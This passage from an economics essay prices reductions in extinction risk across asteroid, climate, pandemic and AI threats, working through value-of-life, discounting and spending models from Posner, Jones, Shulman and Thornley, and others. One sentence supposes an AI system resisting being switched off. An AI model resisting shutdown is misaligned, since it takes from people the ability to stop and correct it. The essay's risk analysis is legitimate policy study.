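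Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of improving health systems to defend against engineered diseases. The World Bank had estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the cost over a century to get the $250 billion figure that Thorstad reconsidered. They assumed the spending would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

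They multiplied that 1% by three different estimates of the baseline risk:

- An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave median estimates, for extinction by 2100, of 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.
- A study of laboratory research on dangerous viruses gave the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic starting in the US. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied it by eight to cover deliberate misuse and research in other countries, and then assumed that 1 such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
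- They extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

The best-known earlier estimate, from Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), is for a plan to find dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect any on course to hit Earth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report his result as about $2.50 per year of human life saved. They adopted his measure of the loss, which assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years. If the risk is 1 in a million per century and the plan halves it, the plan saves 8 billion years of life on average, which would cost $20 billion at $2.50 each. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the cost as $1 billion, which works out to about 12 cents per year of life.

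The table below converts all these estimates to the total price of a 0.01-point cut. The totals are not discounted, so a dollar spent in 2090 counts the same as a dollar spent today.

| Measure | Total cost | Points of risk removed | Price per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search and deflection (AI Impacts) | $21.5 billion | 0.000043 | $5 trillion |
| Asteroid search and deflection (Matheny) | $20 billion | 0.00005 | $4 trillion |
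| Geoengineering (AI Impacts) | $86–860 billion | 0.0088 | $100–980 billion |
| Emission cuts (AI Impacts) | $100–270 trillion | 0.0088 | $120–300 trillion |
| Health systems, conference survey (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $250 billion | 0.0005–0.02 | $125 billion–$5 trillion |
| Health systems, laboratory accidents (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $250 billion | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–1,600 trillion |
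| Health systems, wars and terrorism (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $250 billion | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–50 trillion |

The two asteroid estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because AI Impacts took its 50% success rate from Matheny. None of these estimates is a marginal price. Wulfsohn points out that he costed complete solutions, including the expensive last steps. The first steps could be far cheaper for a danger on which little has been spent, as was true of AI when he wrote.

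Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention strengthening the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons, as one possible first step. In 2017 the office had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Strengthening the office would cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's health systems, though nobody has measured how much risk it would remove.

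### Why the reduction is harder to know than the cost

Boslough (2019) calls the cost side of planetary defence "relatively straightforward", since an analyst can price each part of the programme, such as surveys and orbit calculations. The same is broadly true of biosecurity, where the World Bank's highest figure for improving health systems is less than twice its lowest. But the prices derived from Millett and Snyder-Beattie differ by a factor of 12,500, entirely because the baseline risk varies. The $250 billion cost and the 1% reduction in risk are the same throughout.

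Even that range doesn't include the uncertainty about the 1%, the share of extinction risk that better health systems are assumed to remove. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used their judgement to lower it from the World Bank's 20%, which was for ordinary pandemics. If the true share were only 0.1%, every biosecurity price in the table would be ten times as high.

AI Impacts' range also leaves out uncertainty about the reduction in risk, because Wulfsohn used the same 0.0088 percentage points at both ends. He derived that number from work by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who put the chance of at least 6°C of warming at 11% if greenhouse gases reach 700 parts per million and at 1.2% if they reach only 500. These figures compare the risk with and without a policy, but the risk is of extreme warming, not extinction. To estimate the effect on extinction risk, Wulfsohn took a rough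 estimate that climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing an unbounded disaster over 200 years, and assumed that the policy would reduce that chance in about the same proportion.

If 6°C of warming always meant extinction, the same policy would remove 9.8 points of risk instead of 0.0088, and the price per point would be about 1,100 times lower. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but the price depends heavily on how likely such warming is to cause extinction, and there is almost no evidence about that. Geoengineering could raise the risk of extinction if people used it badly, and it would then have no price per point because it would not remove any risk.

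Most of these measures have other benefits, so their full cost overstates the price of reducing extinction risk. Suppose cutting emissions costs $2 trillion a year and prevents $1.5 trillion of ordinary damage from floods, heat and crop failure. Only the remaining $500 billion is the price of the lower extinction risk. If the policy prevented more than $2 trillion of ordinary damage, it would be worth paying for on those grounds alone, and the lower extinction risk would cost nothing extra. Wulfsohn accepts that his figures are too high for this reason.

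Some measures save money. A country that dismantles nuclear weapons no longer has to maintain them, and two companies that agree not to race each other may both spend less. These measures can still be difficult, because a government may fear being attacked once it has disarmed, and a company may expect its rival to cheat.

Whether a measure is good value also depends on how much future lives count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with future lives discounted at 5% a year, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations. Saving a year of life would then cost between $1,300 and $52,000 using the risk estimate from the conference survey, and between $330,000 and $16 million using the one from laboratory accidents. Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 reasonable in health care. A health minister who cares mainly about people alive today would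 therefore have to decide which risk estimate to believe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research before anyone commits large sums.

### Posner's reverse calculation

The American judge Richard Posner proposed a way to judge spending without first choosing a probability. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), he divides what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause:

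implied yearly probability = yearly spending / loss

If the best estimate of the probability is much higher than the result, the government is probably spending too little. This calculation applies the break-even rule in reverse and assumes that the measure removes the whole risk.

Parson (2007) reviews Posner's book in *The Big One* and goes through his example of asteroids, on which governments were then spending about $4 million a year.

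| Asteroid | Posner's loss | Probability implied by $4 million a year | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km wide, kills everyone | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
| 2 km wide, kills 1.5 billion people | $3,000 trillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |

Spending of $4 million looks about right for the larger asteroid but 3,000 times too low for the smaller one. Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

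Oddly, killing everyone has a lower dollar cost in the table than killing a quarter of humanity, because Posner valued a life at $2 million for the smaller asteroid and $50,000 for the larger one. He argued that people care much less about risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. If a life is valued at $2 million in both rows, the implied probability for the larger asteroid falls to 1 in 6 billion, and the spending looks at least 60 times too low for that asteroid as well.

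Parson's more general objection is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss, when the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose that spending *E* a year leaves a yearly probability of *P* = *k* × *E*^(−*a*), so that 1% more spending cuts the probability by about *a*%. The government wants to keep the sum of its spending and the expected loss, *E* + *P* × *L*, as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

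*E* / *L* = *a* × *P*

Posner's rule is therefore exactly right only if *a* = 1. If spending 1% more would reduce the risk by only 0.1%, the right budget is a tenth of the expected loss. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right budget is zero, however bad the disaster would be. If one cheap measure would eliminate the risk, the government should pay for it and spend no more.

The asteroid conclusion holds despite this objection because the gap is so large. Even if *a* were only 0.01, spending on the two-kilometre asteroids should have been about 30 times higher. But a government can't use the method to decide what to buy or when to stop. The expected loss from those asteroids was $12 billion a year on Posner's figures, and astronomers later found most of the large ones for far less than one year's expected loss.

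When the gap is smaller, accounting choices can change the conclusion. Posner also applied the method to sudden, severe climate change and found that US spending implied a probability of about 1 in 39,000 a year. Parson points out that Posner counted the roughly $2 billion spent on climate science but not the $3 billion spent on technology, and that the disaster would probably be decades away. Correcting for both raises the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000, in the middle of the range Parson considers plausible, so the spending looks about right rather than too low. Government budgets also leave out much of the cost of limiting climate change, which people pay through higher energy prices.

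### When the price is giving something up

The only evident way to remove the risk from the Brookhaven collider was not to run it. Posner estimated that the collider would cost $1.7 billion to build and operate and that ten years of research there would be worth $2.1 billion, so cancelling it would mean forgoing a net benefit of $400 million. He put the risk of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over the ten years. On those figures, cancelling the collider would have cost $40 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, much less than any price in the earlier table.

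Posner valued the loss at about $500 trillion after discounting, which makes the expected loss $500 million. This is slightly more than the $400 million benefit, so he suggested that the experiment might not be worth running. Johnson showed how easily that result can be reversed. Posner had admitted that he "plucked" the value of the research, $250 million a year, out of the air. Johnson arbitrarily chose $350 million instead, valued each life at $35,000 rather than $50,000, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

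The risk estimate matters even more. Using the CERN theorists' bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years as the probability gives an expected loss of only $10 million, while the Brookhaven panel's intermediate bound of 2 in a million gives $1 billion. The collider passes Posner's test only with the lower figure. Parson thinks people will make such a decision according to whether they put prudence or the pursuit of knowledge first, then choose numbers to justify it.

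### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Chad Jones set out a similar choice for AI in a 2024 model, which he wrote before he went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. As Platypus Economics describes it, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, and the chance of surviving is 0.99^40, or 67%. Avoiding the one-in-three chance of catastrophe therefore means giving up that wealth.

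Whether people should take the bet depends on how much good the wealth would do. Economists often assume log utility, which means that each 1% rise in income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they are. Suppose that this amount is 0.01, that death scores 0, and that life today scores 6, meaning that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Life with 45 times the income then scores 6 + ln 45, or 9.8. A 67% chance of 9.8 is worth 6.6, which is more than 6, so people should take the bet.

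Alternatively, wellbeing could have a ceiling. Suppose it equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. Life today still scores 6, and a small rise in income is worth as much as before, but no amount of wealth can lift the score above 7. Life with 45 times the income scores 6.98, and a 67% chance of that is worth only 4.7. People should refuse the bet, even if AI would make them infinitely rich.

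The same numbers give the best time to switch the AI off, if people can do so and keep what they have gained. Under log utility, another year of growth always adds about 0.1 to wellbeing, while the expected loss from another year of risk is 1% of the wellbeing people already have. That loss is 0.06 today and reaches 0.1 after about 40 years, when wellbeing reaches 10 and people should stop. With the ceiling, each year of growth adds less than the last, so people lose less by stopping as they get richer. They should stop after less than five years, when they are a little over one and a half times as rich as today.

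The case for the 40-year bet depends on how highly people value life today, as well as on log utility. If life today scored 8 instead of 6, a 67% chance of the richer life would be worth 7.9, slightly less than life today, and people should refuse. In the model, the danger also ends when people stop, which would not be true of an AI system that resisted being switched off.

Longer lives change the result more than greater wealth does. People already risk dying of heart disease and cancer, so they might accept some risk of an AI catastrophe in return for cures. The following table uses the same scores to show the largest one-off risk of death a person should accept for 45 times the income, with and without a doubling of her remaining years.

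| Wellbeing | Income only | Income and twice the remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 39% | 69% |
| With a ceiling | 14% | 57% |

If AI doubled lifespans, even someone who gains little from wealth should accept a risk above 50%, provided she cares only about her own life. But unlike cancer, an AI catastrophe would kill her family and everyone else along with her. Anyone who cares about other people's survival, or about future generations, should therefore accept much less risk.

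### The cost of delay

The table compares having advanced AI with never having it. Many proposals would only delay it, so people would get the same benefits later and give up much less. For people alive today, the main loss from a delay is that some would die before the cures arrive.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths, which is 0.375% of the 8 billion people alive. Among those people, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. A five-year delay would need to cut it by more than about 1.9 points. The old would lose more from a delay than the young. Most people who die in a given year have fewer years left than the average person, so counting years of life instead of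 lives would lower the threshold, unless AI would have let them live for many more decades.

Delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer. If researchers have a list of tests that would take six months, the first six months may remove a good deal of risk and the next five years very little, so each further reduction in risk could require a much longer delay. If one company pauses and its rivals continue, it may lose its lead without lowering the risk at all.

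The halt described earlier would cost $50 trillion and remove half the risk from AI. If the baseline risk is 10%, that works out to $100 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, about the same as for the cheapest geoengineering. The figure rises to $500 billion if the baseline is 2%, and to about $2.6 trillion if it is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate.

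## What the value of a statistical life implies people would pay

The long halt to AI development would cost $100 billion or $2.6 trillion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Whether that is too expensive depends on what people would pay for a reduction of that size. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 points cuts each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. People already trade money against risks of about that size when they choose jobs and buy safety equipment, and economists use those choices to calculate the value of a statistical life.

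### Wages, purchases and surveys

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Ten thousand people in the riskier job would together receive an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average the extra risk would kill one of them. The value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. Real jobs are never this alike, so economists compare wages across many occupations and try to separate the extra pay for danger from the pay for skill, experience and discomfort.

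Economists also look at what people spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. Someone who pays $20 for a smoke alarm shows that the protection is worth at least $20 to her, but she might have been willing to pay $50. A third method is to ask people what they would pay. Surveys can cover risks that nobody buys or sells protection against, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys.

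Each method of estimating the value of a statistical life can be inaccurate. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than other people do. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 prices. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it in line with inflation and real incomes.

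If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, each American would pay $1,420 to lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and 330 million Americans would together pay $469 billion. That would cover the halt if it cost $100 billion per 0.01 points, but not if it cost $2.6 trillion. The total counts only American lives. People in poorer countries would pay less because they have less money, so multiplying the American figure by 8 billion would overstate the world total.

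### A change at the EPA

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its clean-air rules prevent. The change covers ozone and fine particles, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says the agency thought its old method suggested more certainty than was justified. The EPA said it would still estimate how much each rule cuts emissions while it considered other methods.

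Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, called it "unprecedented" to value saved lives at zero, according to Newsday. He said these air rules account for most of the lives that recent EPA regulations were expected to save.

The EPA's reason resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of existential risk from AI. Researchers know far more about deaths from air pollution than about extinction, so an agency that considers pollution deaths too uncertain to value would hardly put a value on extinction. But officials who then compare only the dollar amounts will in effect value each life at zero, which is less plausible than $14.2 million.

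### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Their proposed measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would together cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect the measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

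The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
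4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by $246 billion. The measures would break even if they lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1, or by 0.03 if a life is valued at the current $14.2 million.

Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious and also give a version that they find more reasonable.

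| | Cautious case | Less cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The second benefit is about 12 times the first. A factor of five comes from the larger risk reduction, which is their own judgement and the least certain number in the calculation. They defend the smaller risk reduction by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but this restates the claim without adding evidence.

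The baseline risk limits how large the reduction can be. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which gives 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The measures would then break even if they removed about 3% of the decade's risk. If that risk were 0.2%, they would have to remove about 31% of it.

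The result also depends on how preventing a death is valued. Some health analysts value years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 a year, the cautious estimate of the benefit falls to $412 billion, only just above the cost. At $50,000, a figure American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be $206 billion, less than the cost of the whole package. Shulman and Thornley think many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost.

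Much of the package doesn't depend on estimates of unprecedented disasters. By their figures, the measures against pandemics account for about $300 billion of a total of $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the US at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost per year. To be worth spending, the remaining $20 billion, for nuclear war and AI, would then need to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 0.003 percentage points.

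Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Those years are worth about $517 billion, so the package is worth its cost even without counting future generations. This is part of why they expect voters to accept it. Some measures might be worth buying only if countries share the cost. For example, a measure that cut risk by the same 0.1 points for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the US alone in the cautious case, but worthwhile for a group of countries.

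### What the tournament forecasts are worth

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to forecasts from the 2022 tournament, using the superforecasters' low estimates for AI. Its author values a life at $7 million, discounts at 3% a year, and warns that the calculations have not been checked. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last column shows what the US should pay to reduce the risk by 1% of its current level.

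| Cause | Forecast risk by 2050 | Value to the US of removing 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.73% | $8.4 billion |
| Nuclear war | 1.83% | $21 billion |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.015% | $0.17 billion |
| Any cause | 3.85% | $44 billion |

These are minimum values because they assume that exactly a tenth of people die. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, which would raise the first value to about $58 billion.

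Removing 1% of the risk from AI is worth $300 million a year to Americans if the value is spread over the 28 years to 2050. Ord estimated that the whole world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing the risk from AI in 2020. Even at the top of that range, the spending would have been worthwhile if it removed a sixth of 1% of the risk. NASA spent $150 million on near-Earth objects in 2019, and on these figures it would have to remove about a quarter of the risk from natural disasters to justify spending that much every year. Nobody knows how much risk either budget removes, but the AI spending would be justified by removing a far smaller share.

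### Jones's spending condition

Shulman and Thornley test one package at one price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much it would be best to spend, assuming that companies will develop advanced AI anyway. Jones had earlier used a model to weigh the economic growth AI could bring against its danger, and he produced both the model and this paper before he moved to Anthropic.

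In the new model, a person divides her income between consumption *c* and spending *x* on safety. The risk of extinction, *δ*(*x*), falls as she spends more, and the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing she gets from consumption, *V* is the value of the life she will have if she survives, and *β* discounts it. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in safety. If *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, this condition becomes

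*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls if spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This rule is much the same as the corrected version of Posner's method, in which the right budget is the expected loss multiplied by the effectiveness of spending.

For a rough answer, Jones sets *η* at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 180. Multiplying *η*, the risk and *v* gives 1.8%, and he concludes that it could be worth spending at least that share of GDP.

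The full model needs more assumptions, because spending becomes less effective as the easiest reductions run out. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing most of the assumptions at random from the ranges in the last column.

| Assumption | Baseline | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by spending a full year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
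| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| Yearly discount rate | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

He also assumes that wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling. In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending in the baseline case rises to 29.5% of GDP.

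People should spend nothing when the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones approximates this condition as

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the baseline case, *W* is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, *W* falls to 0.06 and the left side to 0.3, and the best spending is zero.

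Without the approximation, the model's break-even risk is about 0.24%. If the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI by 2050 are treated as the risk for the coming decade, the superforecasters' 0.03% falls below that level and implies no spending, while the AI specialists' 1.1% implies spending about 17% of GDP. The simulations can't show which estimate is right because their range of risks is an assumption. Jones drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would choose a very different range.

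### Counting all ten years of the cost

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with *W*. People would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would give up about $88,000 of consumption to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

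The mismatch arises because Jones's draft of March 2025 counts how ten years of spending affects the risk, but subtracts the wellbeing lost from only one year of spending. Counting the cost in all ten years divides the benefit of each dollar by ten, so a risk of 10% justifies the spending the draft recommends for a risk of 1%. The table shows the best yearly spending with the cost counted for one year and for ten. The figures in the first column for risks up to 2% come from the draft, and the rest come from its formula.

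| Risk of extinction with no spending | Counting one year of cost | Counting ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The break-even risk rises from 0.24% to 2.4%, and the optimal spending would be zero in most of the simulations. Jones's published chapter repeats the draft's main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. The arithmetic supports that conclusion for people who put the risk at 5% or more, but not for those who put it at 1%.

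Someone who believes the risk is 1% could still have reason to spend something. In the baseline case, even the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $280 billion, lowers the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points. That is about $800 billion per 0.01 points, 20 times what Shulman and Thornley's package costs for the same reduction, though their package addresses catastrophes that some people survive. Jones's formula doesn't allow for a few cheap measures that do a lot of good, and a government that finds some should buy them.

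His rough calculation allows for such measures because it directly assumes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01%. The 1.8% is the total for the whole decade as a share of one year's consumption, which comes to about $1,000 per American, or $330 billion overall. That is close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but all of it would be spent on AI, while they set aside at most $10 billion for AI.

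### Growiec and Prettner's much higher figures

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates a far higher willingness to pay. It considers a planner who acts for all of humanity and faces a 10% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes control. If AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption each year to remove the risk.

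This is the most the planner would pay for complete safety. Jones's figure is the best amount to spend when spending only partly works, so a country could be willing to pay 87.5% and still be right to spend far less. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their calculation shows that success would be extremely valuable, but not that a larger research budget would achieve it.

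Their 87.5% assumes log utility, under which the share of consumption that the planner would pay is

1 − exp(−*p* × (ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*))

where *p* is the risk, *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, *g* is the growth rate and *ρ* is the discount rate. Fast growth accounts for much of the result. If consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back by only about seven years.

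The amount the planner would pay also depends on the value of life. Their results imply that ln *C* is about 10.8, which makes a year of life worth 10.8 times a year's consumption. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, implies a ratio of only about 4.5. Using 4.5 in the formula lowers what the planner would pay from 87.5% to 77%. If the economy also grew at its historical rate of 1.75%, the planner would pay 40%.

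Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest immediate risk of extinction that the planner would accept in return for the economic growth from AI. With log utility it is 45%. With a ceiling on wellbeing, which they consider more realistic, it is 0.28%. But the lower figure depends on their choice of *C*, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption and puts people so close to the ceiling that more wealth can hardly improve their lives. What people pay for safety, as measured by the value of a statistical life, implies that a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. At that value, the planner would accept a risk of about 20%.

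### Large risks and limited incomes

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of death of around 1 in 10,000, and it can't apply unchanged to very large ones. If it were $14.2 million for every risk, a person would pay $142,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death and $14.2 million to avoid certain death, which is more than almost anyone has.

Log utility shows roughly where the simple multiplication fails. If a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, someone who faces an immediate risk *p* of death would give up a share 1 − exp(−4.5*p*) of her consumption for the rest of her life to eliminate it.

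| Risk of death removed | Simple multiplication | With log utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.045% of consumption | 0.045% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 45% | 36% |
| 50% | 225% | 89% |

The two methods give nearly the same answer for risks up to 1%. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points and costs about $1,200 per person over ten years, so this objection hardly affects their result. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies $14.2 million by a 50% chance of doom.

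Income can also limit how quickly people pay. Jones points out that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, while GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. People could spread the payment over many years, since it protects several decades of life. A government can borrow to do that for them, but a family without savings can't easily raise even a few thousand dollars at once.

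A wage premium may also measure the wrong thing. A roofer who accepts an extra $1,420 is thinking about his own death, while extinction would also kill his children and everyone else he knows. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley think deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues warrant a higher value too. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk everyone shares than to an equal risk each person faces separately. These points suggest that the usual figure is too low for extinction, though they don't show by how much.

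### The discount rate

The discount rate has little effect on the value of preventing a disaster in the next few years, but the effect grows with time and is very large by the end of the century. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit, received after ten years, is worth $646 billion today at 7% and about $1.04 trillion at 2%. Preventing one death in 2100, valued at $7 million, is worth about $47,000 today at 7% and $1.6 million at 2%.

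According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, a 2003 White House circular tells US agencies to calculate costs and benefits at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and to count only effects within the country. *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that a 2023 revision lowered the central rate to 2% and replaced the 7% rate with a different method. The White House withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

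The effect is visible in the tournament valuations, even at 3%. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about 13 times as likely by 2100 as by 2050, but removing 1% of the 2100 risk is worth only about three times as much as removing 1% of the 2050 risk ($10.5 billion compared with $3.4 billion).

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues for a zero discount rate when human survival is at stake, because ordinary rates give distant generations almost no weight. That is a reasonable moral position, since a death in 2100 is no less bad than a death today. But the value of a statistical life measures what living people would pay for their own safety. An analyst who applies it at a zero rate to people born centuries from now calculates what the present generation ought to pay, which may be far more than it would agree to.

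### The comparison with Covid

Jones supports his figures with the American response to Covid-19. The disease killed 1.3 million Americans, and he puts its mortality rate at about 0.3%. People cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade or two, so a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country can bear a sacrifice of that size, but it is weaker evidence about willingness to pay. People stayed at home to avoid a danger that was already killing their neighbours, and some had no choice about losing income because businesses closed. The loss was also brief, while Jones recommends spending for a decade. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody claims 4% was the right amount.

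The amount lost is also much lower than the value of a statistical life might suggest. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 per person, while avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 at $10 million a life. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% to calculate that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. People may still value their lives as much as economists think, because the 28% was for avoiding every death, while staying at home prevented only some of them, and further closures might have saved few lives for their cost.

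### Paying to avert several catastrophes

A government can't work out what people would pay for safety from several catastrophes by adding up what they would pay to avert each one. For example, people might be willing to give up 60% of their consumption to end the threat of nuclear war, and 60% to end the threat from AI, but they couldn't give up 120% to end both.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in 2015 that the total is always smaller than the sum, in a model where each catastrophe permanently destroys part of people's consumption and wellbeing has a ceiling. If people would pay a share *w*₁ of consumption to avert one catastrophe and *w*₂ to avert another, a simple version of their result for the share *w* they would pay to avert both is

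1/(1 − *w*) − 1 = [1/(1 − *w*₁) − 1] + [1/(1 − *w*₂) − 1]

If people would pay 50% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so *w* is 67%. After averting the first, people are poorer and safer, and they would pay only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second.

A project can therefore pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail as part of a larger plan. Suppose averting each of these catastrophes costs 40% of consumption. Either one is worth averting on its own, because people would pay 50%. But once they have paid to avert one, they should not pay to avert the other, because they would then be willing to pay only 33%. If separate agencies each analysed one catastrophe, they would recommend both projects, and doing both would leave the public worse off than doing only one.

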